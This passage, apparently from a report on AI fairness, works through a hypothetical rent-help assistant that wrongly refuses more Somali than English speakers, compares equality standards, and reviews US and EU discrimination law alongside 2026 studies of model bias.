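Parity testing can reveal the same problem in an assistant. Suppose 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Somali speakers ask about help with rent, and all of them qualify. The assistant wrongly turns away 5% of people who ask simple questions and 30% of those who ask hard ones, such as questions about irregular hours. Although it ignores names, it wrongly turns away 100 English speakers and 200 Somali speakers, because 200 of the English speakers and 600 of the Somali speakers ask hard questions.

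Suppose also that 80% of English speakers who get the right answer go on to receive the money, but only 50% of Somali speakers who get it do, because the form is in English. The city is considering whether to have staff check enough of the Somali speakers' hard questions to prevent 100 errors, or to have the assistant offer Somali speakers help with the form, which would raise their 50% to 90%.

| Policy | Same answer to the same question? | Wrong answers (English / Somali) | People who get the money (English / Somali) |
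|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the user's group** | Yes | 10% / 20% | 720 / 400 |
| **Check Somali speakers' hard questions** | No | 10% / 10% | 720 / 450 |
| **Help Somali speakers with the form** | No | 10% / 20% | 720 / 720 |

Each policy meets only one standard of equality: the first gives equal answers, the second equal error rates and the third equal benefit. Equal error rates here match what Kusner and colleagues call equality of opportunity, because everyone who asks qualifies, so the only possible error is to turn someone away.

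The city may not have to choose. If it improved the assistant so that both groups got wrong answers to only 10% of their hard questions, the error rates would fall to 6% for English speakers and 8% for Somali speakers. Translating the form would help reduce the remaining difference. These changes cost more than adding a line to the system prompt, but neither makes one group worse off or requires the assistant to guess who is Somali.

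A model can also treat every group equally badly. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small Qwen model write about Christian and Muslim men and women at work. For each of the four groups, the model used stereotyped words in more than 5% of texts when it continued a story, but in less than 5% when it wrote a personnel memo. A tester would have missed the problem with the stories by measuring only the gaps between groups or by testing only memos.

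### Unequal treatment and unequal effect in law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people worse because of their group, from disparate impact, using a neutral rule that harms one group more without a good enough reason. An instruction to be stricter with Somali residents would be disparate treatment. The city's rule about residents whose right to live in the country is unclear applies to all groups, so a complaint about it would be one of disparate impact.

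A gap that appears when only the name changes looks like unequal treatment, but it doesn't settle whether the law counts it as discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the same causal idea of discrimination in résumé tests, fairness definitions and American law. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the law defines disparate treatment as the causal effect of perceived race. Another problem is that people at the city may not have intended the gap or known about it.

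The best-known measure of unequal effect is the four-fifths rule, from hiring guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The assistant passes easily, because the ratio of the two groups' success rates is well above 0.8. It would fail only if it answered fewer than 73.6% of questions under Somali names, which would mean refusing more than 26% of them, over three times the rate for English names. The rule can be much stricter for a less common outcome. If the assistant mentioned a housing supplement in 70% of replies to one group and 50% of replies to the other, the ratio would be 0.71, and the assistant would fail.

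In 2026, the American government largely stopped pursuing claims of unequal effect, known as disparate impact. In a June opinion, the Justice Department said the 1978 guidelines' approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII, the main law on discrimination at work (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory for harming one group more than others, unless the harm is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, followed in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final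 rule but projected one for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

Title VII itself still covers disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes a reply in which former EEOC leaders argue that Supreme Court decisions support enforcing that part of the law. An employer that screens applicants with a language model therefore still takes a legal risk if it ignores unequal effects.

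Title VII concerns employment, so it doesn't cover the city's advice about rent. But a city that receives federal money must obey Title VI of the same act, which forbids intentional discrimination by race, colour or national origin in the programmes that the money supports. For a general chatbot, the Federal Trade Commission's retreat may matter more, because the commission's powers over consumer products are not limited to jobs or schools.

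European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Its Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids both in employment, education, social protection and the supply of goods and services. The directive doesn't mention chatbots, but advice about public benefits could plausibly fall under social protection. The EU's general rules on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly cover work. Unless national law goes further, the same gap might therefore be unlawful between ethnic groups but lawful between religious groups.

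Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* that the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools both focus on listed applications, such as education and employment. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses also includes systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules may fall outside that category, but the case is less clear if it tells Amina that she doesn't qualify and she gives up.

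### Do people care most about the largest gaps?

The size of a gap matters in law and in most bias tests. Alexander and colleagues tested whether it also matters to ordinary people. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each of several groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. In these roles, the model made everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The researchers kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

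They then showed 500 American adults pairs of these cases, drawn from a set of 306, and asked which of the two deserved priority for a bias review. The participants made 8,010 choices. Larger gaps got higher priority only when the groups differed in political ideology, and the correlation was just 0.26. It was 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity. Participants gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which everyone in a group made the same choice.

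Participants' explanations suggest why the size of a racial gap mattered so little. They often asked whether the group was a legitimate reason for the choice. They mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their comments on race, compared with 5% for ideology. Someone who thinks race should make no difference may object to a small gap as much as to a large one. With politics, participants could often imagine a reason for some difference, so an extreme difference stood out.

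The study doesn't show that people are indifferent to the size of racial gaps in general. With only 20 invented people per group, a gap had to be fairly large to be significant, so participants never compared a large gap with a tiny one. Individual judgements were also very noisy, which would weaken any correlation. On the pairs that many participants saw, two people agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. The model was also role-playing members of each group, not advising them, so the cases mainly concern how it portrays people.

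Participants also overlooked some stereotypes because they found them believable. In one scenario, women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it matched how women behave. Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority overall. One of these cases, in which every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag, ranked 276th out of 306.

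If the city asks residents which gaps to fix first, it should therefore include people from the affected groups and record their disagreements as well as the average ranking. A panel with few Somali members might give low priority to fixing vague answers for Somali residents because most members have never needed the assistant to explain the rules for new arrivals.
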